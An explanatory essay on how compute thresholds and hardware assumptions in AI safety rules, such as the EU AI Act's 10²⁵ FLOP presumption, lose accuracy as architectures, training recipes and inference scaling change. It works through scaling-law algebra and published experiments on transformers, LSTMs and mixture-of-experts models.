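# How compute and hardware assumptions in AI safety plans become obsolete when architectures change

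## What safety plans assume about compute and hardware

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Governments, companies and researchers use it to estimate how dangerous a model might be. Some of their plans name an amount of compute below which a model probably cannot do serious harm. Others name a type of computer that anyone building a dangerous model would need. Both kinds of plan depend on facts about the technology that engineers keep changing.

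The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities. Under *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Nobody has to show first that the model can do anything dangerous. If a developer later reached the same capabilities with a hundredth of that compute, the presumption would not cover the new model. The Commission could still designate it by a separate decision, but only after someone had noticed the model.

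### Compute, training and scaling laws

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines a model as a large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a certain way, called the architecture. The architecture determines how the model processes information and what calculations it needs. In training, developers expose the model to a lot of data, and a program adjusts the parameters until the model's predictions improve. Most of this happens in one long stage on broad data, called pre-training. Shorter stages follow, such as fine-tuning on examples of a particular task. Training compute is the total compute used across all these stages. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question, and inference compute is the compute this takes.

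Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetical step on numbers that can have a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens total compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s its speed. In Heim and Koessler's worked example, an Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, is rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s and performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, reaching the European figure of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 1,000 such chips running for a year, or 53,000 running for a week. Real runs need more chips or more time because chips seldom work at their rated speed.

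Planners would have little use for such totals without scaling laws. Researchers measure how well a model has learned by its loss, the amount of error in its predictions. When they train larger and larger models of one architecture, the loss falls along a smooth curve that comes close to a power law. In its simplest form:

L = k / C^a

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and k and a are constants that researchers fit to their results. Every tenfold increase in compute divides the loss by the same factor, 10^a. Solving for C gives C = (k / L)^(1/a), which predicts the compute needed to reach a chosen loss before training begins. The constants, however, are specific to one architecture and training method. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that better architectures and training algorithms have steeper curves.

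Loss also doesn't directly measure the capabilities and risks that a planner wants to know about. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for a near miss. Even if they are right, nobody can tell from a loss curve at what point a model could help design a pathogen. Heim and Koessler explain that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that each correlation is imperfect. They conclude that compute is a very crude proxy for risk and should serve only as a first filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that a compute threshold should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

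### Why planners chose compute

Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case for relying on compute, even though it is a crude proxy. They compare it with data, algorithms and skilled people, which developers also need. Once someone has published an algorithm, others can copy it at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object with limited capacity, and whoever holds it can stop others from using it.

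Large collections of chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and a large data centre can cost several billion dollars to build. An inspector can count the chips and look up their speeds. A few companies also dominate the supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres, the Taiwanese firm TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and one company, ASML, built the lithography machines TSMC relied on. Sastry and colleagues concede that finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner runs there.

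Timing matters at least as much. A developer can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists, but can estimate training compute beforehand from the design and the amount of data. European lawmakers relied on this. According to *Recital 112*, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, developers allocate compute before a run begins, and they must notify the authorities within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Cost also helps keep small organisations out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, assuming what they call an optimistic price for renting chips.

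Another reason to intervene at training is that it may be the last stage at which the activity is big enough to detect. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Anyone who obtains a copy of the parameters can run the model on modest equipment, perhaps in another country.

Sastry and colleagues say that control through compute works best when a capability takes a great deal of compute, compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data centre. They judged that long-run trends were slowly weakening all three conditions, and they do not claim that this control will last. But they argue that greater efficiency also helps the leading developers, so as long as more compute keeps producing more capability, the most capable models at any moment will come from the few organisations with the most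 compute.

That answer works well for a plan meant to watch the leaders but poorly for one meant to guard against a fixed danger. A model that can guide a novice through making a weapon is still dangerous after a better model appears. According to the journal article, the leaders' head start partly solves this problem by giving others time to build defences before an ability spreads. How much this helps depends on how long the head start lasts.

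### Four assumptions

The most important assumption is that a given capability needs at least a certain amount of training compute. Heim and Koessler defend it only if the architecture and training algorithm stay the same, in which case a developer who cuts compute to get under a threshold also cuts capability. Specialised models are already an exception. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, about a hundredth of the compute used for models like GPT-4. The US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked on taking office in 2025, allowed for this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

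Planners also assume that so much compute requires a large cluster of chips that an outsider can recognise. The physical reason is that chips working on one model must keep exchanging results, and the links between them, the interconnect, are fastest within a single site. Ansari (2026) surveys twenty ways of monitoring or restricting hardware in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and finds that most rely on data centres being central and identifiable. Distributed training, which splits one run across separate sites with limited communication between them, would undermine this assumption, and an unfamiliar chip design might too. Sastry and colleagues expected little from new kinds of hardware. They judged quantum computers distant and poorly suited to training, chips modelled on neurons useful mainly for inference, and optical computing mostly speculative. But they were asking whether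 new hardware would remove the need for compute, which is a broader question than whether an inspector could recognise it.

A rule that counts only training compute assumes that capability is mostly fixed when training ends. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the European, American and British regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to inference compute. This gap could matter because later improvements can be large. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that improvements made after pre-training could be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. In a hypothetical example from Ansari, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ when it can try many answers or reason at length.

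Finally, planners assume that these relations change slowly enough for rules to keep up. European lawmakers knew their figure would become outdated, and *Recital 111*, as published by the European Commission, calls for adjusting it as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. This works only if officials act faster than the technology changes. Heim and Koessler thought officials could, because they expected any shift in the link between compute and risk to be gradual. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At the low end, the requirement drops tenfold in a little over two years, which a legislature might keep up with, but at the high end the same drop takes less than seven months.

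Few plans rely on all four assumptions equally. A timeline forecast, such as Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors of 2020, estimates how much compute it would take to train a model that could do most human intellectual work, and when someone will be able to afford that much. A company testing trigger is a rule in a developer's own safety policy that calls for new tests once compute has grown by a set factor. Export limits deny chips to rivals. Under the kind of treaty Barnett describes, states would ban training above a threshold, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and check one another's compliance.

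| Plan | Capability needs a minimum of training compute | That compute needs a large, recognisable cluster | Capability is mostly fixed when training ends | Change is slow enough to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline forecast | Yes: this is the quantity it estimates | No | Largely: later gains would bring the date forward | Yes: it extends past trends |
| Legal threshold | Yes | Partly: for checking what developers report | Yes, where no duty covers inference | Yes: between one revision and the next |
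| Company testing trigger | Partly: compute sets the date, and tests measure capability | No: the company knows its own compute | Partly: gains can arrive between tests | Yes: between one test and the next |
| Chip export limit | Yes: fewer chips must mean less capability | Yes: officials must recognise the chips | Partly: scarce chips also limit inference | Yes: for the chip specifications |
| Treaty verified through data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless inspectors also monitor inference | Yes: and many states must agree to each change |

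The treaty is the most exposed to changes in architecture, and it also has to work against governments with a motive to cheat. The company trigger is the least exposed, because a wrong compute figure would only make a test happen at the wrong time, and the test would still measure capability directly. Export limits fall in between. Chips are useful for inference as well as training. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a US rule of November 2026 that covers the computing capacity foreign data centres provide to Chinese companies.

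### Three kinds of failure

An assumption can fail in different ways, and the remedy for one may be useless against another.

In the familiar case, efficiency improves steadily as developers find better data, training recipes and settings, and the compute needed for a given result falls each year. The threshold then becomes outdated, like a sum of money in an old statute after years of inflation. Officials can revise the figure or state it in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the method relative to a reference method. According to the journal article, which also makes the comparison with inflation, there is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment.

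A new architecture changes the curve that planners took the figure from. The constants k and a described models of the old type, and researchers cannot know what replaces those constants until they have trained a range of new models. The transformer, which underlies most current language models, is the obvious precedent. Its inventors had about as much data and compute in 2017 as their predecessors, according to Sastry and colleagues, but the design let developers get much more out of both. Past rates of improvement are a weak guide to such a change. Barnett is right that a spectrum runs from routine progress to a new paradigm, so some cases will be hard to classify. A workable test is whether the old curve, shifted by a constant factor, still fits the new models.

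In the last kind of failure, the count is accurate but no longer tracks what planners chose it to track. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, can cause this. Ansari describes how a developer could train a large "teacher" above the threshold, never release it, and sell a capable "student" whose own training fell below the threshold. The unit can also become outdated. Most training now uses floating-point arithmetic, but if developers moved to whole-number arithmetic, a rule that counted only FLOP would miss the work, which is why Heim and Koessler prefer the term "operations".

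Barnett places inference scaling, in which a model runs for longer to give better answers, on the spectrum between routine progress and a new paradigm. For a rule based on training compute, it fits better as a failed measure, because a developer can report a reasoning model's training compute accurately and the figure still doesn't reflect what the model can do when it runs for longer. If officials responded by lowering the threshold, they would bring in many harmless models from universities and small firms and still have no control over how long anyone runs the reasoning model.

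## How a new architecture changes the compute a capability needs

To measure how much compute a new architecture saves, researchers must compare it with an old one at equal performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) does this with a function f(C), the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method reaches a given performance with compute C, the new method reaches it with C / f(C). An f of 4 means the new method needs a quarter of the compute. "Method" covers everything about training except the amount of compute, so f can describe a better training recipe as well as a new architecture. It counts only training compute, so it leaves out methods that reduce training compute by running the finished model for longer.

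Researchers have usually reported the gain as a single number. Whether one number is enough depends on the shapes of the two scaling curves.

### A shifted curve or a steeper one

Suppose the old method follows the scaling law L = k / C^a and the new one follows L = k′ / C^a′. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the new method's compute gives:

f(C) = (k / k′)^(1/a′) × C^(1 − a/a′)

If a and a′ are equal, the exponent of C is zero and f is constant. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the new curve is a straight line parallel to the old one, shifted to the left. A planner can correct the old compute figure by dividing it by f. If a′ is larger than a, the new line is steeper and the gap widens as compute grows, so no single correction works at every scale.

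Real curves flatten as they approach an irreducible loss, the error that remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. Gundlach and colleagues subtract this loss before fitting their curves, and the derivation works the same way on the remainder. But if the old method stops improving before it reaches the new method's performance, f has no finite value, so no compute estimate based on the old method could have included the capability.

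To see how much the slope matters, suppose that a is 0.06 and a′ is 0.09, so that f grows with the cube root of C, and that f is 2 at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

| Compute the old method needs | New method, if f stays at 2 | New method, if f grows | f in the growing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2 |
| 10²¹ | 5 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 20 |
| 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²¹ | 200 |
| 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²³ | 2,000 |

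Testing both methods only at 10¹⁸ FLOP cannot distinguish the two cases. Yet if a capability took 10²⁷ FLOP with the old method, the compute it needs with the new one is still well above the European threshold of 10²⁵ in one case and far below it in the other. The exponents are plausible, since Gundlach and colleagues fitted 0.067 for the LSTM, a common language-model design before the transformer, and 0.093 for the transformer.

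Testing at several small sizes gives an estimate of the slope, but the planner still has to extrapolate over many orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the prediction. If f in the example grew with the fourth root of C instead of the cube root, it would be about 360 at 10²⁷ FLOP, not 2,000. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods do worse than the old ones at small scale but better at large scale. A laboratory that screened new ideas on small models would reject them.

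A new training recipe can also make f grow. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on bigger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training data as C^0.27. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla paper found that parameters and data should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the later advice is right and calculate how much more compute the earlier advice would have required. The two recipes need nearly the same compute around 10²⁰ FLOP, but by 1.3 × 10²² the newer one needs 3.7 times less, and the gap keeps widening. The architecture is the same throughout, so a planner who watched only for new architectures would miss a change like this.

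### Mixture of experts

Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts architecture, which processes each token (a word or part of a word) with only some of the model's parameters, whereas an ordinary "dense" model uses all of them. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of the dense model's large blocks with many small networks, called experts, and a gating mechanism sends each token to a few of them. In most layers of DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024), each token goes through nine of 257 experts, one that all tokens share and eight that the gate picks. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token.

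A common rule puts training compute at 6 × active parameters × tokens. For each token, an active parameter takes part in about two operations to make the prediction and about four more to work out the correction. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens in pre-training, so the total is:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A dense model with the same total number of parameters, trained on the same amount of text, would take:

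6 × (671 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The first figure is a third of the European threshold and the second is six times the threshold. But f compares models of equal performance, and the dense model would probably perform better because it would apply all 671 billion parameters to every token. The difference in compute therefore does not show that the architecture made DeepSeek-V3 eighteen times more efficient.

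*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model had 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and the dense model had 6.1 billion. The two performed about equally, with the mixture-of-experts model slightly ahead, but it used a little over seven times less compute. Dividing its total parameters by its active parameters would have suggested a saving of about twenty-one times, because that calculation assumes it performs as well as a dense model with 17.5 billion parameters.

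DeepSeek compared its model with a large dense one, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has eleven times as many active parameters. DeepSeek-V3's base version won on most tests, scoring 61.6 against 49.0 on a set of mathematics problems, but Llama was slightly better at predicting text from a standard collection. Which model counts as "equal" therefore depends on the measure. The models also differed in their data and training methods, and DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in its training text since its previous model, so these scores don't show how much of the difference came from the architecture.

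If a dense model needs f times as much training compute as a mixture-of-experts model of equal capability, a dense model equal to DeepSeek-V3 would have needed f × 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP if f is above about 3, and published estimates fall on both sides of 3. Gundlach and colleagues settle on 2 after reviewing the literature, while Tian and colleagues get more than 7 at 10²² FLOP. Some papers state the gain as a percentage saving instead. Under the convention in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), a 40% saving corresponds to an f of about 1.7.

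The disagreement extends to how f changes with compute. Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models and found that f grows with compute as a power law. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the scaling law's constants and not its exponents, in which case f would hardly grow. For a threshold near 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, at least a thousand times the scale of Tian's estimate, the growth of f may matter more than whether f is 2 or 7 today.

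### How long a threshold lasts

Gains accumulate as developers adopt one method after another. Suppose that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year. A capability that needs R FLOP today will need R / g^t after t years, and it will reach a threshold T when:

t = ln(R / T) / ln g

If a capability now takes 10²⁶ FLOP and the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, the formula becomes t = ln 10 / ln g. The threshold then keeps the capability in scope for 2.1 years if g is 3 and just under 7 months if g is 60, the two ends of Barnett's range. If g is only 1.3, the capability stays in scope for 8.8 years.

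The slowest of these rates is for hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite a 1.3-fold yearly improvement in computation per dollar. Cheaper chips do not reduce the FLOP that a capability needs, so this rate gives the time until the run costs a tenth as much. For algorithmic efficiency, they cite a threefold yearly improvement, estimated from released models. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Together, the two rates reduce the cost of reaching the capability 3.9-fold a year, or tenfold in about 1.7 years. Cheaper hardware does not affect a rule that counts FLOP, but it does lower the cost barrier that keeps small organisations out.

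A threshold's lifetime grows with the logarithm of its safety margin, so officials have to square the margin to double the lifetime. Raising the margin from ten to a hundred, for example, means covering every model in a further order of magnitude of compute.

If a new architecture immediately cuts the compute requirement by a factor of J, the threshold becomes obsolete after (ln 10 − ln J) / ln g years. With g at 3, a J of 5 shortens that time from 25 months to under 8, and a J of 10 makes the threshold obsolete on the day developers adopt the architecture. The relevant J is f(10²⁶), the gain at the compute scale of the capability, but experiments with small models measure f at smaller scales.

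A further difficulty with g is that when f grows with compute, the measured rate of progress can keep rising after invention has stopped. Leading developers have increased their training compute about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. If f grows with the cube root of compute, that increase alone raises f by 60% a year. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM. It doesn't improve at all when measured against dense transformers, if mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain, as they assume. Officials who restate a threshold in effective compute would therefore have to choose a reference method and a scale, and different choices could give very different answers.

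This also helps the planner. For a fixed capability, C is fixed, so f(C) is a single number, and the requirement falls once when developers switch methods rather than continuing to fall as the largest models grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay of August 2026, argues on these grounds that a hard limit on the size of training runs might hold for longer than a trend of 3 a year suggests. Under such a limit, developers would benefit less from methods whose gains grow with scale, and would have more trouble discovering them. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on most future gains being of this type, and Forethought concedes that the evidence for gains made after pre-training is inconclusive.

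### Who benefits

A planner also needs to know who can use the saving. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models this in two steps. The hardware determines how many operations a given sum of money buys, and the training method determines how much performance those operations produce. Improvement in either step has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys more performance, so those who spend the most can reach higher levels than before.

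One illustration of this uses three groups: large investors in compute, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics. At first nobody can train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investors get there first, then the companies, and finally the individuals and academics. By then the large investors have moved on to something better, but everyone has access to Capability X, including whatever is dangerous about it.

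The basic model assumes constant budgets and equal access to new methods. Pilz and colleagues relax both assumptions, which mostly favours the leaders, because their spending has grown faster than anyone else's and they increasingly keep their methods secret. Other factors help everyone else. Where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, the leaders eventually can't improve further and the rest catch up. If a leader publishes a model's parameters, or a spy steals them, others get the capability without paying for the training.

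Because f grows with compute, the two effects are uneven. In the table's example, a developer with 10¹⁸ FLOP to spend gets what used to take 2.8 times as much, but a developer with 10²⁴ gets what used to take 2,800 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues therefore conclude that algorithmic progress has mainly helped those with large budgets. Wider access is still a concern, because the capability that took 10²⁷ FLOP now takes 5 × 10²³. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, its cost falls from about $700 million to $350,000, which a great many companies and every government can afford, though a hobbyist still can't.

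During their head start, leaders could find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that such defences work everywhere, because even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. In their account, groups reach a given capability one after another because efficiency improves gradually. If a new architecture brought one large gain and its inventors published it, the first two groups might reach the capability almost together, leaving little time to prepare a defence.

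### The size and date of the next gain

These formulas can't predict an invention, because k′ and a′ are unknown beforehand. Past gains may not help predict one either. Forethought suggests that inventions may fall into separate groups, each discoverable only once developers can run experiments of a certain size. If so, the methods discoverable at 10²⁷ FLOP need not resemble those found at 10²³, and could be more or less powerful.

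The date of a jump in efficiency is as uncertain as its size, because very different histories can produce the same average rate. If efficiency triples every year, it grows about 59,000-fold in a decade. If it grows 1.5-fold a year and also makes a single thousandfold jump, the total is almost the same. A compute threshold with a tenfold margin would last 2.1 years under the first history and 5.7 years under the second, unless the jump came sooner.

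## Controlled experiments on architecture and training efficiency

Released models differ in data, design and size, so it is hard to tell by comparing them whether efficiency rose steadily or in a few jumps. A controlled experiment changes one thing, keeps the rest the same and measures how much compute each version needs to reach the same loss. Each comparison requires training many models, so researchers outside the large companies can usually afford it only at small scale.

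Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in language model efficiency that Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated for 2012 to 2023. Their experiments directly reproduced only a small part of that gain. Most of the rest of their explanation relies on extending fitted curves far beyond the data.

### Removing one component at a time

The experiments began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time, and retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

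| Component | Older version | Newer version | Compute needed by the older version, relative to the newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for adjusting the parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Where the network rescales its internal values | After each block | Before each block | 1.87 times |
| Encoding of word order | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 times |
| Function applied inside each block | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 times |
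| Method of rescaling | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09 times |
| Timetable for the learning rate | Earlier schedules | Cosine decay | Under 1.05 times |

These gains do not multiply. The team also built a "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reverting the positional encoding, activation function, normalization and learning-rate schedule together. Multiplying the separate results predicts that it would need about 3.5 times as much compute as the modern version, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. The team compares this to a Model T engine, which would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. A planner who multiplies the gains from a dozen papers will overestimate the total.

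Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, report results that fit this pattern. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Loss on different texts is not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. By 2025, newer recipes had cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 and newer data by a factor of 12. Combining the two changes cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, compared with the 44 obtained by multiplying the separate factors.

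The large share for data may not hold at the frontier. Patel and Han point out that a small model benefits a lot from careful filtering because it has little capacity, while a large one can absorb poorer text. They also think many model improvements were valuable mainly because they kept very large runs from failing, which a small run cannot show.

### Transformers against LSTMs

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer processes all tokens in parallel. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, retro transformers and modern transformers on the same text, with the same tokenizer and tuning procedure. The transformers ranged from about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs from 1.6 to 20.5 million.

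The two transformers had almost the same scaling exponent, 0.089 for the retro version and 0.093 for the modern one, so years of refinements shifted the curve without making it much steeper. The LSTM's exponent was only 0.067, so its disadvantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss.

The experiments leave most of the 22,000-fold estimate unexplained at the first of these loss levels. The team took further gains from other studies: 2-fold for mixture of experts, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better tokenizers. Multiplied by the 7.9-fold gain from the LSTM comparison, these give a total of about 76-fold, which is 290 times smaller than the estimate.

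To explain more of the gap, the team extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for the compute frontier in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to transformers trained on Kaplan's advice gives a 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla correction multiplies this by 3.7 and the scale-independent changes by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. (The paper's abstract gives 6,930.) The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the decade's progress might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would give.

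Because the two curves diverge, the measured rate of progress depends on how fast compute grows as well as on the reference method. Forethought illustrated this with figures from the first version of the paper. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months, with compute growing as it did between 2017 and 2025. When compute was held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch away from LSTMs.

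*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the usual formula for effective compute misspecified and considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. In that case, a breakthrough in a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop producing gains. The paper also treats the evidence that past gains favoured large scales as conclusive, but this result depends too heavily on extrapolation to justify that certainty.

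### How a rule fitted on small models misdirected large ones

The Chinchilla correction shows how extrapolation can go wrong. Under Kaplan's exponents, a developer with ten times as much compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Under Chinchilla's, model size and text should each grow by a factor of about 3.2. Developers followed the earlier advice for about two years and built models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

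Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula, in which N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Training compute C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a fixed compute budget forces a trade between N and D. Minimising the loss L under that constraint makes the best N grow as C^(β/(α+β)), where α and β are the exponents on N and D in the fitted loss equation. The original fit had α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28, which gives an exponent of about 0.46. A later re-analysis corrected small errors in the fitting and got 0.51. Both are well below Kaplan's 0.73.

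Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace most of the disagreement to how the two teams counted parameters. A language model's embedding is a large table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan's team left this table out of its counts, while Hoffmann's included it. The table is a negligible share of a very large model, but it makes up about half of a model with 10 million other parameters. As small models grow, the table's share shrinks, so the rest of the model grows faster than the whole. Kaplan's models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and in that range the effect is large enough to make the exponent too high.

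To check the explanation, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for models the size of Kaplan's, and excluded embeddings from the parameter counts. The resulting exponent was 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's. They also trained five real models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. For the same runs, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings. Hoffmann's team had attributed the discrepancy to the learning-rate schedule, but changing the schedule made little difference.

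Kaplan's rule fit small models well, and a developer could not have learned from those runs that it would fail for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula which implies that if a developer still followed the rule at the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the Chinchilla recipe could match the resulting model with about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/46 of the compute. Nobody has trained such a pair of models, so this estimate depends on the accuracy of the Chinchilla constants.

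Newer work suggests that the Chinchilla formula can also give inaccurate predictions. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas to runs that all have the same ratio of tokens to parameters, then uses them to predict loss in runs with other ratios. On average, Kaplan's formula explained 50% of the variation in loss and Chinchilla's explained 78%. In *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's accuracy far outside the fitted range depended on which runs were used to fit it. It predicted about as well as a newer formula when fitted to a full grid of model and data sizes, but had about six times the newer formula's error when fitted to an L-shaped part of the grid.

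### How far the LSTM comparison reaches

The LSTM result relies on a longer extrapolation than Kaplan's advice did. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusions extend about five orders of magnitude further. The gap between the two architectures might change with scale.

The extrapolation for the LSTM is even longer. The published constants imply that an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, so the LSTM's curve has to hold for about eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM trained for the study.

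Embeddings also make up a large share of the small models' parameters, as they did in the models that misled Kaplan's team. The largest LSTM had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and represented each one with 384 numbers, so the embedding took up 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters. In the largest transformer, the embedding took up less than half. Gundlach and colleagues avoided the counting error by measuring compute directly. But they fitted the LSTM's exponent to models whose recurrent layers held a small fraction of the parameters, and it is hard to know how those layers would behave if they made up most of the network.

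The team's sensitivity test shows that the total gain depends heavily on the exponents. The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, but raising or lowering the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%, while keeping the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, changes the total gain from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. Better tuning of the LSTM alone could narrow the gap by that much. The team acknowledges that it found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the progress in every variation the team tested.

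*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough check on the extrapolation at the scale of 2017. It uses figures from the paper that introduced the transformer, which compared it with the best translation systems of the day. One earlier system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a transformer did as well or better with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. From this comparison and a second at larger scale, Sanderson and colleagues estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain in compute efficiency. Forethought reports that the LSTM curves give a gain of about 91-fold at that scale. The comparison is loose because the rival systems were not all LSTMs and the measure was translation quality. It supports a large gain at 10¹⁸ or 10¹⁹ FLOP, though perhaps smaller than the curves predict.

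Independent evidence on the exponents is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models that also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, and a 2022 study of machine translation that found little difference between transformers and transformer-LSTM hybrids. However, the 2022 study measured how loss fell with more data rather than more compute.

Another objection, from Epoch AI, is that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Gains that depend on growing compute cannot easily explain this improvement. Better data could, and the LSTM experiments did not vary the data. The best reading is that a change of architecture can produce a gain that grows with scale, and that the transformer probably did. The size of that gain at 10²² FLOP remains uncertain by about two orders of magnitude.

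### Gains that survive at small scale

Under a limit on chips, developers would have to rely mainly on gains that don't depend on scale. Sanderson and colleagues tried to measure how much progress a developer could make without more compute. They trained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each.

Rotary encoding, layer normalisation and FlashAttention (a way of organising the attention calculation that mainly saves time) were expected to help at any model size. Together they gave a compute-equivalent gain of 3.5 on the smaller model but only 1.8 on the larger one. Two sizes are too few to fit a trend, but the gain roughly halved when the model size doubled, which is poor evidence that it is independent of scale.

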